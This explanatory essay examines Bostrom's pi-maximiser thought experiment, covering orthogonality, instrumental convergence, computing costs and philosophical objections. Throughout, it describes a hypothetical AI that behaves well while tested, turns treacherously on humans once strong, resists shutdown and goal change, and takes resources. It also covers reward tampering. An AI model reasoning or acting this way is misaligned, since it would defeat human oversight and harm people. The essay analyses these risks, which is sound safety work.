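# Would a superintelligence that only wanted digits of pi care about humans?

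## What is the thought experiment, and where does it come from?

The pi-maximiser is an imaginary superintelligent machine whose only goal is to have as many digits of pi computed as possible. Pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and its decimals go on forever without settling into a repeating pattern, so the machine would never run out of work. The example is a way of asking how a mind far more capable than any human would treat people if its goal had nothing to do with them.

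The thought experiment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford when he wrote it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, first mentions it in passing, alongside a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that maximises paperclips. He was warning against reading human motives into machines. One could guess that an intelligent alien cares about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

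Bostrom returns to the agent on the last page of the paper. He grants that a pi-maximiser might behave well if the best way to get more digits were to promote human welfare, act morally, or do what its makers intended. But if circumstances changed and it expected to get more decimals by destroying the human species than by continuing to cooperate, Bostrom writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

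The word "instantly" is easy to read past. The machine has not broken down, and it has not acquired a new goal or a grudge. It was comparing two numbers all along, and the larger one is now on the other side. The numbers are expected digits: for each action, take the possible outcomes, multiply the digits of pi in each outcome by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. In symbols, for an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

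E(digits | *a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × digits(*o*)

Suppose the agent cannot wait for better odds and must either cooperate with humanity, which is certain to yield one unit of digits, or attack, which yields a hundred units if it succeeds and none if it fails. Attacking has the higher expected value once its chance of success exceeds 1%, so the agent cooperates if it puts that chance at 0.5% and attacks if it puts it at 2%. A small rise in this one estimate, with no other change inside the agent, completely reverses its behavior.

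Bostrom's conclusion from this is fairly modest. He says it is dangerous to rely on an agent's instrumental reasons to keep it safe if that agent might one day turn its intelligence into extreme power. He does not say that the sinister turn must come, and he begins the sentence with "if and when".

Two years later, Bostrom (2014) repeats most of the pi passage nearly word for word in a chapter of *Superintelligence* that asks whether doom is the default outcome, but he drops the sentence about the sinister turn. He begins the argument with a new premise, that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead that it could shape the future alone. He also moves the remark that human beings might be threats to the agent and "certainly constitute physical resources" from a footnote to the main text. His conclusion is starker too, that humanity could easily go extinct, and quickly.

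In the book, the successor to the sinister turn is what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters. For a pi-maximiser the two ideas mostly coincide, because a failed attack would probably get it switched off, and then it couldn't compute any more digits. The sinister turn, the 2012 version, is more general because it also covers an agent that has been strong enough to win for years but has held back because people were still useful to it.

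### Earlier versions

An earlier story of this kind came from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. He suggested that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, might take over all of Earth's resources to build itself better supercomputers. Bostrom retells this as the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe" and credits Minsky, citing Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. In Bostrom's version, the machine turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who had wanted the answer.

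Somebody asked for the proof in this story, and the proof itself does no harm. All the damage comes from the equipment. The same holds for pi, whose digits are harmless. But the Riemann hypothesis is either true or false, so that task has a natural end, whereas pi has no last digit.

The reasoning behind both stories owes most to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless somebody explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The paper came out in a conference volume the following February, and Omohundro (2008) opens it with a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. He says that without special precautions the robot will resist being turned off, break into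 other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

He explained why in a ten-minute talk at the same conference. A robot that has been turned off can't play chess, so by its own standards shutdown is about the worst thing that can happen to it. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and wanting to play chess gives the robot no reason to avoid hurting others to get them. In the transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, compares the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the argument to friends, while very smart adults kept arguing against it.

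Every step of the chess argument also applies to a machine that wants only digits of pi. Bostrom acknowledges that he builds on Omohundro's papers, which he calls pioneering, but he objects to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return every year, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of things they do want. A pi-maximiser would seek power for much the same reason.

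### Terms and the two theses

A terminal goal, which Bostrom calls a "final goal", is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve a terminal one. The pi-maximiser has one terminal goal and any number of instrumental goals, such as electricity, faster processors and, for a time, the goodwill of the people who run the power station.

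Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He deliberately leaves out wisdom and goodness because he wants to know what a system could bring about, and a system can be very effective without being wise. A superintelligence is then a machine that surpasses humans in general intelligence, and for most of his argument he imagines one that is far better than any person at working out how to achieve its goals.

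The first of his two theses, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or ...". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where one can move along either axis without moving along the other. Bostrom's axes are intelligence and final goals.

"More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system that lacks the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid, and so does not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" limits the claim to what is logically possible. Bostrom says the thesis does not mean it would be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes, although he thinks the goal of calculating pi would be technically easier to install than human values.

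The instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents with these different goals would have in common. Bostrom holds that attaining several instrumental values would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for "a wide range of ...", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

He discusses five, and each has a plain reading for the pi-maximiser:

- Self-preservation: if it survives, it can go on computing.
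- Goal-content integrity: if its future self still wants digits, there will be more digits.
- Cognitive enhancement: a better mathematician finds faster algorithms.
- Technological perfection: better chips get more digits out of the same energy.
- Resource acquisition: more matter and energy means more chips.

The argument needs both theses. Orthogonality allows for a pi-maximiser but doesn't predict how it would behave, and is compatible with a machine that sits in a basement printing decimals. Convergence is Bostrom's reason for thinking that it would do more than that. He claims to predict only that the agent would pursue these intermediate goals, not how, because a superintelligence might well use means that no human has thought of.

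### What "caring about humans" can mean

Whether a pi-maximiser would care about humans depends on which of three things one has in mind by caring.

One way to care about humans is to value their welfare for its own sake, as most parents value their children's. A pi-maximiser does not care about humans in this sense, because by definition it values only digits of pi. If "care" had no other sense, that definition would settle the question.

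A pi-maximiser could also care about humans as a means to its goal. Bostrom calls this caring "instrumentally", a term he uses of an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake but needs to survive to get something done. If the pi-maximiser depended on a few thousand engineers to produce its digits, it would have reason to keep them fed, safe from disease and reasonably content, but also to replace them as soon as something else could do their work with fewer resources.

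In the weakest sense, caring about humans means only not harming them, which requires no attitude toward them at all. People leave most beetles alone without valuing or using them, because beetles are seldom in the way. Someone who hopes that a superintelligence would ignore humanity is hoping for this. Whether it would do so is an open question, unlike whether it would value humans for their own sake, because the answer depends on what the agent needs and where it can get it.

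For a while, all three could look alike from outside. Bostrom argues that friendly and unfriendly AIs both have reason to behave nicely when tested in a closed environment before release, so nice behaviour there does little to tell them apart.

### The argument in six steps

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sets out his general case in three points: the lead that the first superintelligence might gain, the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument that a pi-maximiser would eventually destroy humanity, or let it perish, is easier to follow in smaller steps, including one that he leaves mostly unstated. The steps are as follows.

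1. Such a mind is possible. Superhuman skill at planning can go together with a terminal goal as trivial as digits of pi. This is the orthogonality thesis, applied to one goal.

2. It would keep its goal. A machine that came to want something else would compute fewer digits from then on, and the machine as it is now can foresee that, so it has reason to prevent the change. This is Bostrom's goal-content integrity; goal preservation is a plainer name.

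3. It would value humans only by their effect on expected digits. This follows from the agent's having no other terminal goal. Human happiness, suffering and survival enter its calculations only where they raise or lower the count.

4. At some point humans would add fewer digits than they cost. To begin with, the machine needs people to build its chips and keep the power on. That need fades as it approaches self-sufficiency, the state in which it can maintain and expand its hardware and power supply without human labour. The costs remain: people occupy land, use energy, and might try to switch it off. In the 2012 paper Bostrom only supposes that such a point arrives.

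5. From then on it would gain by taking their resources or by removing them as a threat. It need not set out to kill anyone. Human bodies are made of usable atoms, but Bostrom adds that people also depend on a much larger stock of local resources to stay alive, and an agent that took those for its computers would kill them as a side effect.

6. No other reason to spare them would be strong enough. The pi passages pass over this one almost in silence, yet the conclusion needs it. A gain in digits from destroying humanity settles the matter only if nothing else, once the agent has counted it in digits too, outweighs that gain.

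## What exactly would the agent be trying to bring about?

The agent would be trying to bring about physical events, such as a device computing digits of pi and recording them. Its goal has to be about events of this kind because the digits themselves are fixed and no agent can change them.

Bostrom is a little loose about which events he means. Near the start of the 2012 paper, the goal is "to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely", and a machine that produced one digit a year would meet that description as long as it kept running. Such a machine would have reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, but little use for a second power station. The sinister turn on the last page, however, depends on the number of digits mattering to the agent.

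Programs that calculate pi have existed for decades, and none of them is a pi-maximiser. The software behind recent records is y-cruncher, by the programmer Alexander Yee. Given a number of digits to calculate, it works through a long series of arithmetic steps until it has them or the machine fails. It has no model of the power grid or of the people who might switch it off, and it doesn't compare plans. It does save its progress so that a run can resume after a power cut, but a person foresaw that problem and wrote the feature into the code. Yee explains in *y-cruncher* that the feature exists because record attempts now last for months and it is hard to keep a computer running for so long.

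The current record shows the same division of labour. StorageReview, a publication that tests computer hardware, computed 314 trillion digits between 31 July and 18 November 2025 on a single Dell server with two 192-core processors, 1.5 terabytes of memory and forty solid-state drives. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) recognises the result as the most accurate value of pi, and Yee's list for October 2026 shows no longer calculation. The team replaced Windows with Linux, fitted liquid cooling, reserved 4 of the 384 cores for background work and chose drives that could keep the processors busy. The team made all these decisions to get more digits, and y-cruncher made none of them. A pi-maximiser would make them all itself. It would also have reason to influence its electricity contract and the supply of chips, because both affect how many digits it can compute.

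Intelligence alone doesn't make a system plan about the physical world. A system could be brilliant at finding faster formulas for pi and know nothing about electricity. It would plan only over mathematical objects, so it would never consider that somebody might unplug it. The pi-maximiser's plans have to cover the physical world, including the machine it runs on.

### What a digit costs

How much such an agent would want depends on what an extra digit costs. StorageReview's run, like other recent records, used a series that the brothers David and Gregory Chudnovsky published in 1989:

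1/π = 12 Σ (−1)^k (6k)! (13591409 + 545140134k) / [(3k)! (k!)³ 640320^(3k+3/2)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The first term alone gives pi correctly to 13 decimal places. With each new term, the factorials together grow by a factor that approaches 1,728, while the power of 640,320 in the denominator grows by a factor of about 2.6 × 10^17. Each term is therefore about 1.5 × 10^14 times smaller than the one before it and adds about 14.18 digits, so 314 trillion digits take about 22 trillion terms. *An extension of the Chudnovsky algorithm* (2024) presents a series that yields about 153 digits a term, but it isn't ten times faster, because its more complicated terms take more work to evaluate.

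Adding up the terms one at a time would be slow, because the numbers involved grow very long. Programs instead combine neighbouring terms into exact fractions, then combine those fractions, and so on up a tree, a method known as binary splitting. Brent (2018), in *The Borwein brothers, Pi and the AGM*, gives its cost for *n* digits as proportional to M(*n*) log² *n*, where M(*n*) is the cost of multiplying two *n*-digit numbers. He adds that M(*n*) is effectively proportional to *n* log *n* on any computer that fits in the observable universe and has no parts smaller than an atomic nucleus, a limit that is unusually relevant here. The total work is then

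T(*n*) ≈ *c* · *n* log³ *n*

for some constant *c*. Doubling the number of digits multiplies the work by

T(2*n*) / T(*n*) = 2 × (1 + 1/log₂ *n*)³

At the size of the current record, log₂ *n* is about 48, and doubling the number of digits takes 2.13 times as much computing. Doubling the computing therefore yields 89% more digits. This return improves as the agent grows, and would reach 97% at 10^60 digits.

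Real machines roughly follow the formula. In Yee's benchmarks, a desktop with a Ryzen 9 7950X processor takes 100 seconds for 5 billion digits and 219 seconds for 10 billion, a ratio of 2.18, compared with the predicted 2.19. On some large servers, going from 50 to 100 billion digits multiplies the time by 2.3 or 2.4, though Yee warns that their speed is very sensitive to settings.

Some methods are faster in theory, including a family based on the arithmetic-geometric mean that needs only about *n* log² *n* steps. *A Fast Self-correcting π Algorithm* (Sze, 2019) lists reasons why binary splitting still has the advantage in practice, such as the other method's poor use of memory. A superintelligence might well find something better than either. But it would still have to write down every digit, so the work can't grow more slowly than *n*, and any improvement on *n* log³ *n* would bring the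 number of digits closer to exactly proportional to the work.

The storage needed is already proportional to the number of digits. Each decimal digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so the digits from the record calculation of pi fill roughly 130 terabytes. At its peak, the calculation needed about twelve times that much disk space to hold intermediate results.

### Physical limits

Today's hardware is nowhere near the physical limits on energy efficiency. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. StorageReview's server used 4,305 kilowatt-hours, or about 50 millionths of a joule per digit. At Landauer's limit, clearing enough memory to hold one digit would take about 5 × 10^15 times less energy.

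That comparison leaves out the enormous number of intermediate steps behind each digit, but those steps need not use much energy either. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe the standard way around Landauer's limit. A computer can keep all its intermediate results, write out the answer, and then run the whole calculation backwards to its starting state, with no minimum energy use in principle. It would still need energy for fresh memory and error correction, but less in the cold, because the limit is proportional to temperature.

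Physics also limits speed and memory. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, running at the limits set by physics, could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits. Nobody knows how to build this "ultimate laptop", which in operation would look from outside like a fireball at a billion degrees. Its memory could hold about 3 × 10^30 digits of pi, some 10^16 times the current record. By the *n* log³ *n* formula, the arithmetic would take far less than a second, so the machine would reach its memory limit before time became a constraint.

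### Four versions of the goal

"As many digits as possible" can still mean several things, and the differences matter a great deal to anyone living near the agent. The goal could be any of these:

- **Longest run:** the largest *n* for which some memory holds the first *n* digits of pi.
- **Fixed target:** the first 10^15 digits, say, and no more.
- **All copies:** the total number of stored digits, with duplicates included.
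- **Counter:** the number on the agent's own digit counter.

Producing the longest run of digits is the goal closest to what Bostrom has in mind on his last page, and "pi-maximiser" without further qualification means an agent with this goal. The digits have to be written out in full. The Chudnovsky formula already determines every one of them, so if having them implicitly were enough, the agent could achieve its goal by writing down the formula.

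An unbroken run is also fragile. If the memory loses its hundredth digit and has no backup, *n* drops to 99 until the agent repairs it, however many trillions of digits come afterwards. Spare copies don't increase *n*, but they protect against such losses. Isolated digits far along the expansion are worth nothing to the agent. In 2010 Sze calculated the two-quadrillionth binary digit of pi with a formula that can produce a distant digit without producing all the ones before it. That position is still nearly twice as far out as the current record for an unbroken run, but calculating it would not have lengthened the agent's run.

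This agent would have no reason to stop acquiring resources, even after turning the whole Earth into storage. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the matter in a supercluster of galaxies, which they put at 10^43 kilograms, could in practice store at most about 10^69 bits. That is 10^26 bits per kilogram. At the same density, the Earth could hold about 2 × 10^50 digits, more than 10^35 times the current record. Another planet of the same mass would double the agent's storage, and the thousandth planet would add as much as the first. The logarithms in the running time would slightly reduce the return on computing power, but nothing in the goal or the algorithm makes the gain from further resources shrink towards zero.

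The agent would not soon run out of planets, either. Sandberg estimates that a single supercluster contains 3.9 × 10^42 kilograms of planets and other condensed matter, or more than 600 quadrillion Earths. The total is finite because the expansion of the universe puts most matter permanently out of reach. There is therefore some largest *n* that the agent could ever achieve, but it is far larger than one planet's matter would allow.

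#### A fixed target

A target of 10^15 digits, about three times the current record, looks far safer. At StorageReview's efficiency, the computation would take around 14,000 kilowatt-hours, and the result would fill 415 terabytes. A university could provide both without affecting anyone else. The agent would presumably finish and stop.

Bostrom explains in a footnote why an agent with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources after reaching it. He imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification, and correct any that don't. Then it could test them again to be more certain. Each round of tests adds much less value than the one before, but as long as using more resources has no downside and the agent has no better use for them, it keeps testing and acquiring resources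 for more tests.

An agent that worried about errors in its digits of pi would have plenty to check. Sze notes that nobody has found a way of checking *n* digits that is asymptotically faster than computing them. Record-setters rely on spot checks. For the 2019 record of 31.4 trillion digits, a few dozen hexadecimal digits near the end were recalculated with two other formulas, and 29 digits agreed across all three results. That would satisfy most people, but it leaves some probability of error, and the agent could always repeat the entire calculation on different hardware.

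If the agent wants a fixed number of digits, the gains from further checking shrink very fast. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent is already 99.9999% sure that its digits are right. Another round of checks and repairs that removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt raises its expected value by 0.0000009, and the next round by a tenth of that. Almost any penalty for using resources, however slight, would eventually make it stop. The same penalty would have little effect on an agent that wants the longest run of digits, since doubling its resources nearly doubles the number of digits it gets. So a fixed target doesn't guarantee that the agent will use few resources, but it does make its resource use much easier to limit.

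#### Counting every copy

If duplicates count, the agent has little reason to do mathematics, because copying a digit takes less work than computing a new one and raises the count just as much. The easiest strategy might be to fill every memory cell with a 3, since each would be a correct copy of pi's first digit.

Whoever wrote the goal could forbid this by requiring each copy to contain at least the first 25 million digits, but Yee's tables show an ordinary desktop processor computing that many in under a third of a second. After that, the agent would only need to make copies, so it would want storage rather than processors. If anything, it would want more resources slightly more strongly than an agent seeking the longest run of digits, because doubling its storage would exactly double the number of copies, whereas the computation needed for a longer run grows faster than the run's length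 by a logarithmic factor.

#### Reading the counter

An agent that cares about the number on its counter doesn't need digits either, because it can write a larger number into the counter. The computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this kind of shortcut in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. An agent rewarded for what it observes can set the box to show the best possible observation and ignore the world outside. If it is rewarded for the number on its counter, it can make the display show all nines. An agent that wants actual digits would reject this plan, because it would predict a large number on a screen and hardly any digits in memory.

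The counter-watcher may not be harmless, even though it could satisfy itself in a millisecond. Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box would, under reasonable circumstances, behave just like an agent whose only task is to survive. Once its reward is as high as it can go, its only remaining concern is that something might destroy it and end the reward.

How much this agent would want therefore depends on details that a designer might never have thought about. A 64-bit counter can't go above about 1.8 × 10^19, and an agent that needed to see that number only once would be finished immediately. If it wanted the number to stay there, it would have a reason to guard the counter for as long as possible. If it could lengthen the counter, each additional bit would double the largest number that fits, so it would want unlimited memory, just as an agent that really did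 want pi would.

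## Can great intelligence go with so trivial a goal?

The first step of the argument claims only that a superintelligence could exist whose sole goal is to calculate digits of pi. A single possible machine of this kind would make the claim true, however unlikely anyone is to build one. People who hear about the pi-maximiser often object that a mind able to outwit every government on Earth would surely notice that its goal was pointless. But the claim requires only that the machine might fail to notice, or might notice and carry on.

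Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at achieving goals, which can make it seem true by definition that great intelligence can go with a trivial goal. But the definition doesn't settle whether a machine could become extremely good at planning without learning things that change what it wants. For example, it might learn that suffering is bad and lose interest in pi.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because some desire has to be present as well. People who believe a building is on fire head for the exit because they don't want to burn. If Hume was right, a pi-maximiser could come to believe anything about suffering and go on as before, since it has no desire to prevent suffering.

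Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but doesn't want to depend on it, so he describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without having such beliefs. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it plays the part of beliefs and desires, in which case we would learn little about it from a theory of how the two interact.

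The overriding desire is the most familiar of these, since many people think eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway. But it changes the agent slightly, because a machine that had some moral motivation and overrode it would no longer care only about digits. If two plans would produce the same number of digits, it would presumably pick the kinder one. The second possibility is harder to believe of a superintelligence that has read everything humans have written about ethics, unless it can understand all of that writing and still accept none of it.

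### Digits for money

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website about AI alignment, argues without any theory of motivation that great intelligence can go with a trivial goal. It begins with a strange alien who offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. Suppose the alien pays for digits of pi instead. People would know how to go about the work. They would buy servers and hire mathematicians, and they would still stop for lunch, because they need to eat to keep working. They would ask how many digits a given plan would produce, and which plan would produce the most. Those questions would be no harder to answer without the money. A machine could therefore ask the same questions and act on the answers simply because it wants digits.

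The conclusion has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that such a machine is possible. The strong version is that the machine needs no contrived design or handicap, and could be as good at getting digits as an equally capable mind that did it for money. The pi argument depends on something close to the strong version, because a machine that could keep its goal only by avoiding certain thoughts would have a weakness that its human opponents might exploit.

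Both of the machine's questions are factual. Hume observed that statements about what is never seem, by themselves, to imply what ought to be. Arbital applies this separation in the other direction, arguing that one can work out how many digits would result from turning a city into storage without having any view on whether to do it. The pi-maximiser never works out what a city is worth, so it doesn't disagree with people about that.

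Wanting only digits of pi doesn't make an agent's calculations wrong, but believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would. A machine with that belief would make engineering mistakes and, worse from its point of view, get pi wrong. This difference answers a possible objection to reasoning from the number of possible minds. If there are so many that some want only digits of pi, then some must also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to believe that.

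In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, tries to shift the burden of proof to sceptics. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally and, like Bostrom, sets aside a few awkward goals, such as wanting to be stupid. Wanting digits of pi isn't one of them. For any remaining goal, he points out, a sceptic has to claim that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world. That would mean a society with a million years, vast resources and a deep knowledge of AI could not build one, even if it badly wanted to.

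This shows how much the sceptic has to claim, but not that the claim is false. Someone who thinks that great intelligence leads to good values will agree that the society would fail, just as it would fail to build a perpetual motion machine.

Armstrong has a better argument, which uses an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, including hypothetical ones. Suppose the oracle is connected to a second system that has only human-level ability and whose goal is to produce digits of pi. The second system comes up with plans, asks the oracle how many digits each would produce, and carries out the best one. Together they act like a superintelligent pi-maximiser, although neither part is both superintelligent and devoted to pi. Anyone who denies that this could work has to claim that no machine could answer such questions, or that the oracle would stop answering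 them correctly when they came from a system with this goal. The pair is limited, though, to plans that the human-level system can come up with.

Armstrong also cited AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and said it would work with any goal. A reader of Armstrong's draft objected that AIXI as defined can only maximise a reward signal in its own observations, and Armstrong thanked the reader for the correction. AIXI is therefore closer to the agent that watches its counter than to one that wants actual digits in memory.

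Arbital reports a related doubt from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks there is a significant chance, though it isn't his leading hypothesis, that a powerful machine with realistic computing resources could stably hold only certain kinds of goal, perhaps because training can properly supervise only goals about the machine's own sense data. That could rule out a pi-maximiser, but it could also rule out a machine that cares about humans, because neither goal is about sense data. In the comments under the article, Christiano says that most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news, and that he thinks human values are more likely to be ruled out than making paperclips.

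### Grass, Tuesdays and other odd tastes

Philosophers were inventing clever agents with peculiar goals long before anyone worried about superintelligence. These agents are useful for asking whether what is wrong with them is stupidity, some kind of irrationality unrelated to stupidity, or just that they lead bad lives.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, defines a person's good by the plan of life the person would choose after careful reflection, with full information and no mistakes in reasoning. He applies this definition to an imagined man who is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepts that counting grass is this man's good. He would still be surprised to meet him, because he thinks human beings generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more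 complex. But this generalisation is about human psychology and need not hold for a machine.

So the grass-counter is not stupid, and by Rawls's definition he need not be irrational. He may well be wasting his life, but that judgment uses a standard he doesn't hold, and it has no bearing on how well he solves equations. He does mathematics to pay for his hobby. The pi-maximiser is similar, except that mathematics is its goal and it would do everything else to serve that goal.

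Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is meant to describe something worse than a wasted life. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about time, pain or who will suffer. Parfit thinks the man's preference is irrational. Bostrom leaves that question open, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

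In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street examined in more detail how such a person, whom she calls Hortense, would live. According to Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she has to arrange to be forced to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is really changing her goals twice a week, which would make her bad at planning after all.

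Street also describes a man who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even when Tuesday comes. A quirk of evolution has made him go calm once a week, so that he feels the pain but doesn't mind it. He is at peace with himself and doesn't seem especially irrational. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that this man has merely stopped suffering on Tuesdays. Chappell has him choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday in a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday, so that he can't go calm. He does care about suffering on Tuesdays if he prefers the moderate suffering, and he looks as irrational as Parfit's man if he prefers the intense suffering.

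Hortense runs into trouble because she wants different things on different days, whereas a pi-maximiser would always want the same thing and so would never have to hire anyone to restrain it. Chappell objects that the preference itself singles out Tuesdays for no good reason, and one could say much the same about singling out pi. But an arbitrary preference need not cause practical difficulty. For example, a machine that gave itself no credit for digits computed on a Tuesday would do its maintenance on Tuesdays.

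Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant think that any agent acting on a fully consistent set of plans and principles, even a pi-maximiser, is committed to acting ethically. Petersen mentions a counterexample from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. If such a Caligula is possible, a coherent machine that wants only digits of pi presumably is too.

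### Two senses of "intelligence"

A mind that can think about anything can think about its own goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who warn about superintelligence overlook this because they use "intelligence" in two senses. They mean general intelligence, like ours but greater, when they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, but only the ability to find good means to a given end when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense of "intelligence", but deny that the two together form a valid argument.

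Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. In the usual story, this machine works out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no reason why it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

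This is a fair challenge to the pi story too. The software that sets today's records for calculating pi only does arithmetic, and it is harmless. A pi-maximiser is dangerous because it can also reason about power stations and people. It is reasonable to ask why it wouldn't also consider whether pi is worth the trouble.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, thinks great intelligence might go with so trivial a goal. He says in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals and sometimes would, but would rarely change them. It would have to judge whether another goal is better by the goal it already holds, because it has no other standard.

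He also distinguishes between a machine's ability to consider a thought and its ability to conclude that the thought is true. Any superintelligence can consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to conclude that the Moon is. For a pi-maximiser, "some things are more important than pi" may be a similar claim. If "important" means important for getting digits, the claim is false, and a very intelligent machine will not believe it.

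This also helps answer the complaint that the line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary. The machine has a reason to think about power stations and act on what it finds, because doing so gets it more digits, while giving up pi would get it fewer. But Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can hold a fixed final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what he is defending.

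Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees what is right but has no motivation to do it. They doubt that this possibility rescues the case for AI risk, partly because such a machine might have no motivation at all, and then it is unclear why it would be dangerous. But the pi-maximiser is strongly motivated to compute digits of pi, even though none of its motivation comes from morality.

### Knowing that pi is worthless

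Häggström's green cheese reply works only if "important" has no meaning independent of the agent's goal. Moral realists think it has one. They hold that some things are worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants, and that a universe full of digits is not one of them. On this view, a superintelligence would discover this as it discovers everything else, and would then stop pursuing digits.

Häggström takes this possibility seriously, but he shows that it depends on three claims, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The claims are that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that any such agent that discovers it will be compelled to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. If the first has a probability of 60%, the second 70% given the first, and the third 20% given both, the probability that all three are true is about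 8%.

Humans might not be safe even with a perfectly moral superintelligence. Bostrom has considered what would follow if morality required maximising pleasure. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce pleasure from a given amount of matter, so the machine would have strong reason to replace them with something more efficient.

The claim that a machine could know that computing digits of pi is worthless is different from the claim that this knowledge would move it. Moral realists have a reasonable case for the first. A machine that could take over the world would need to know a great deal of mathematics, and mathematical truths aren't physical objects that it could see or weigh, so perhaps it could discover moral truths as well. It would also have a use for them, since it would have to deal with people who care about morality. But we can imagine it explaining better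 than anyone has why digits of pi have no value, and still continuing to compute them.

Some realists would object that such a machine doesn't really understand its own paper, because anyone who understands that an act is wrong has some motivation not to do it. According to Arbital, most modern philosophers who connect moral judgement with motivation make the weaker claim that people who call an act right are saying, among other things, that it motivates them. The pi-maximiser needn't call anything right in that sense.

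But if the stronger view is correct, and really understanding morality requires being moved by it, then the pi-maximiser doesn't really understand morality. It could still predict with great accuracy what people will say and do about right and wrong. Bostrom allows for an agent that lacks some faculty required for full rationality but is flawless at fitting means to ends. The machine's lack of moral understanding wouldn't stop it from taking over the power station.

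The realist's case would be much stronger if planning also required the missing faculty. A reader of Armstrong's draft suggested how it might. To improve itself beyond a certain level, a machine may need philosophical ability, meaning the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can state precisely, such as how to find better principles for making decisions. The same ability might lead every mind that has it to reject arbitrary goals and settle on one particular goal. If both were true, no machine could become superintelligent and still want only digits of pi.

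Armstrong answered that nobody knows enough about philosophical reasoning to rule this out or to call it likely. He couldn't see why philosophical ability should lead to a single goal when nobody expects that of mathematical ability. Another commenter added that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve whatever goal it has, but avoiding arbitrary goals doesn't. This seems right for an agent that already has a clear goal. Humans often don't have one, which may be why philosophy changes our minds about what to want.

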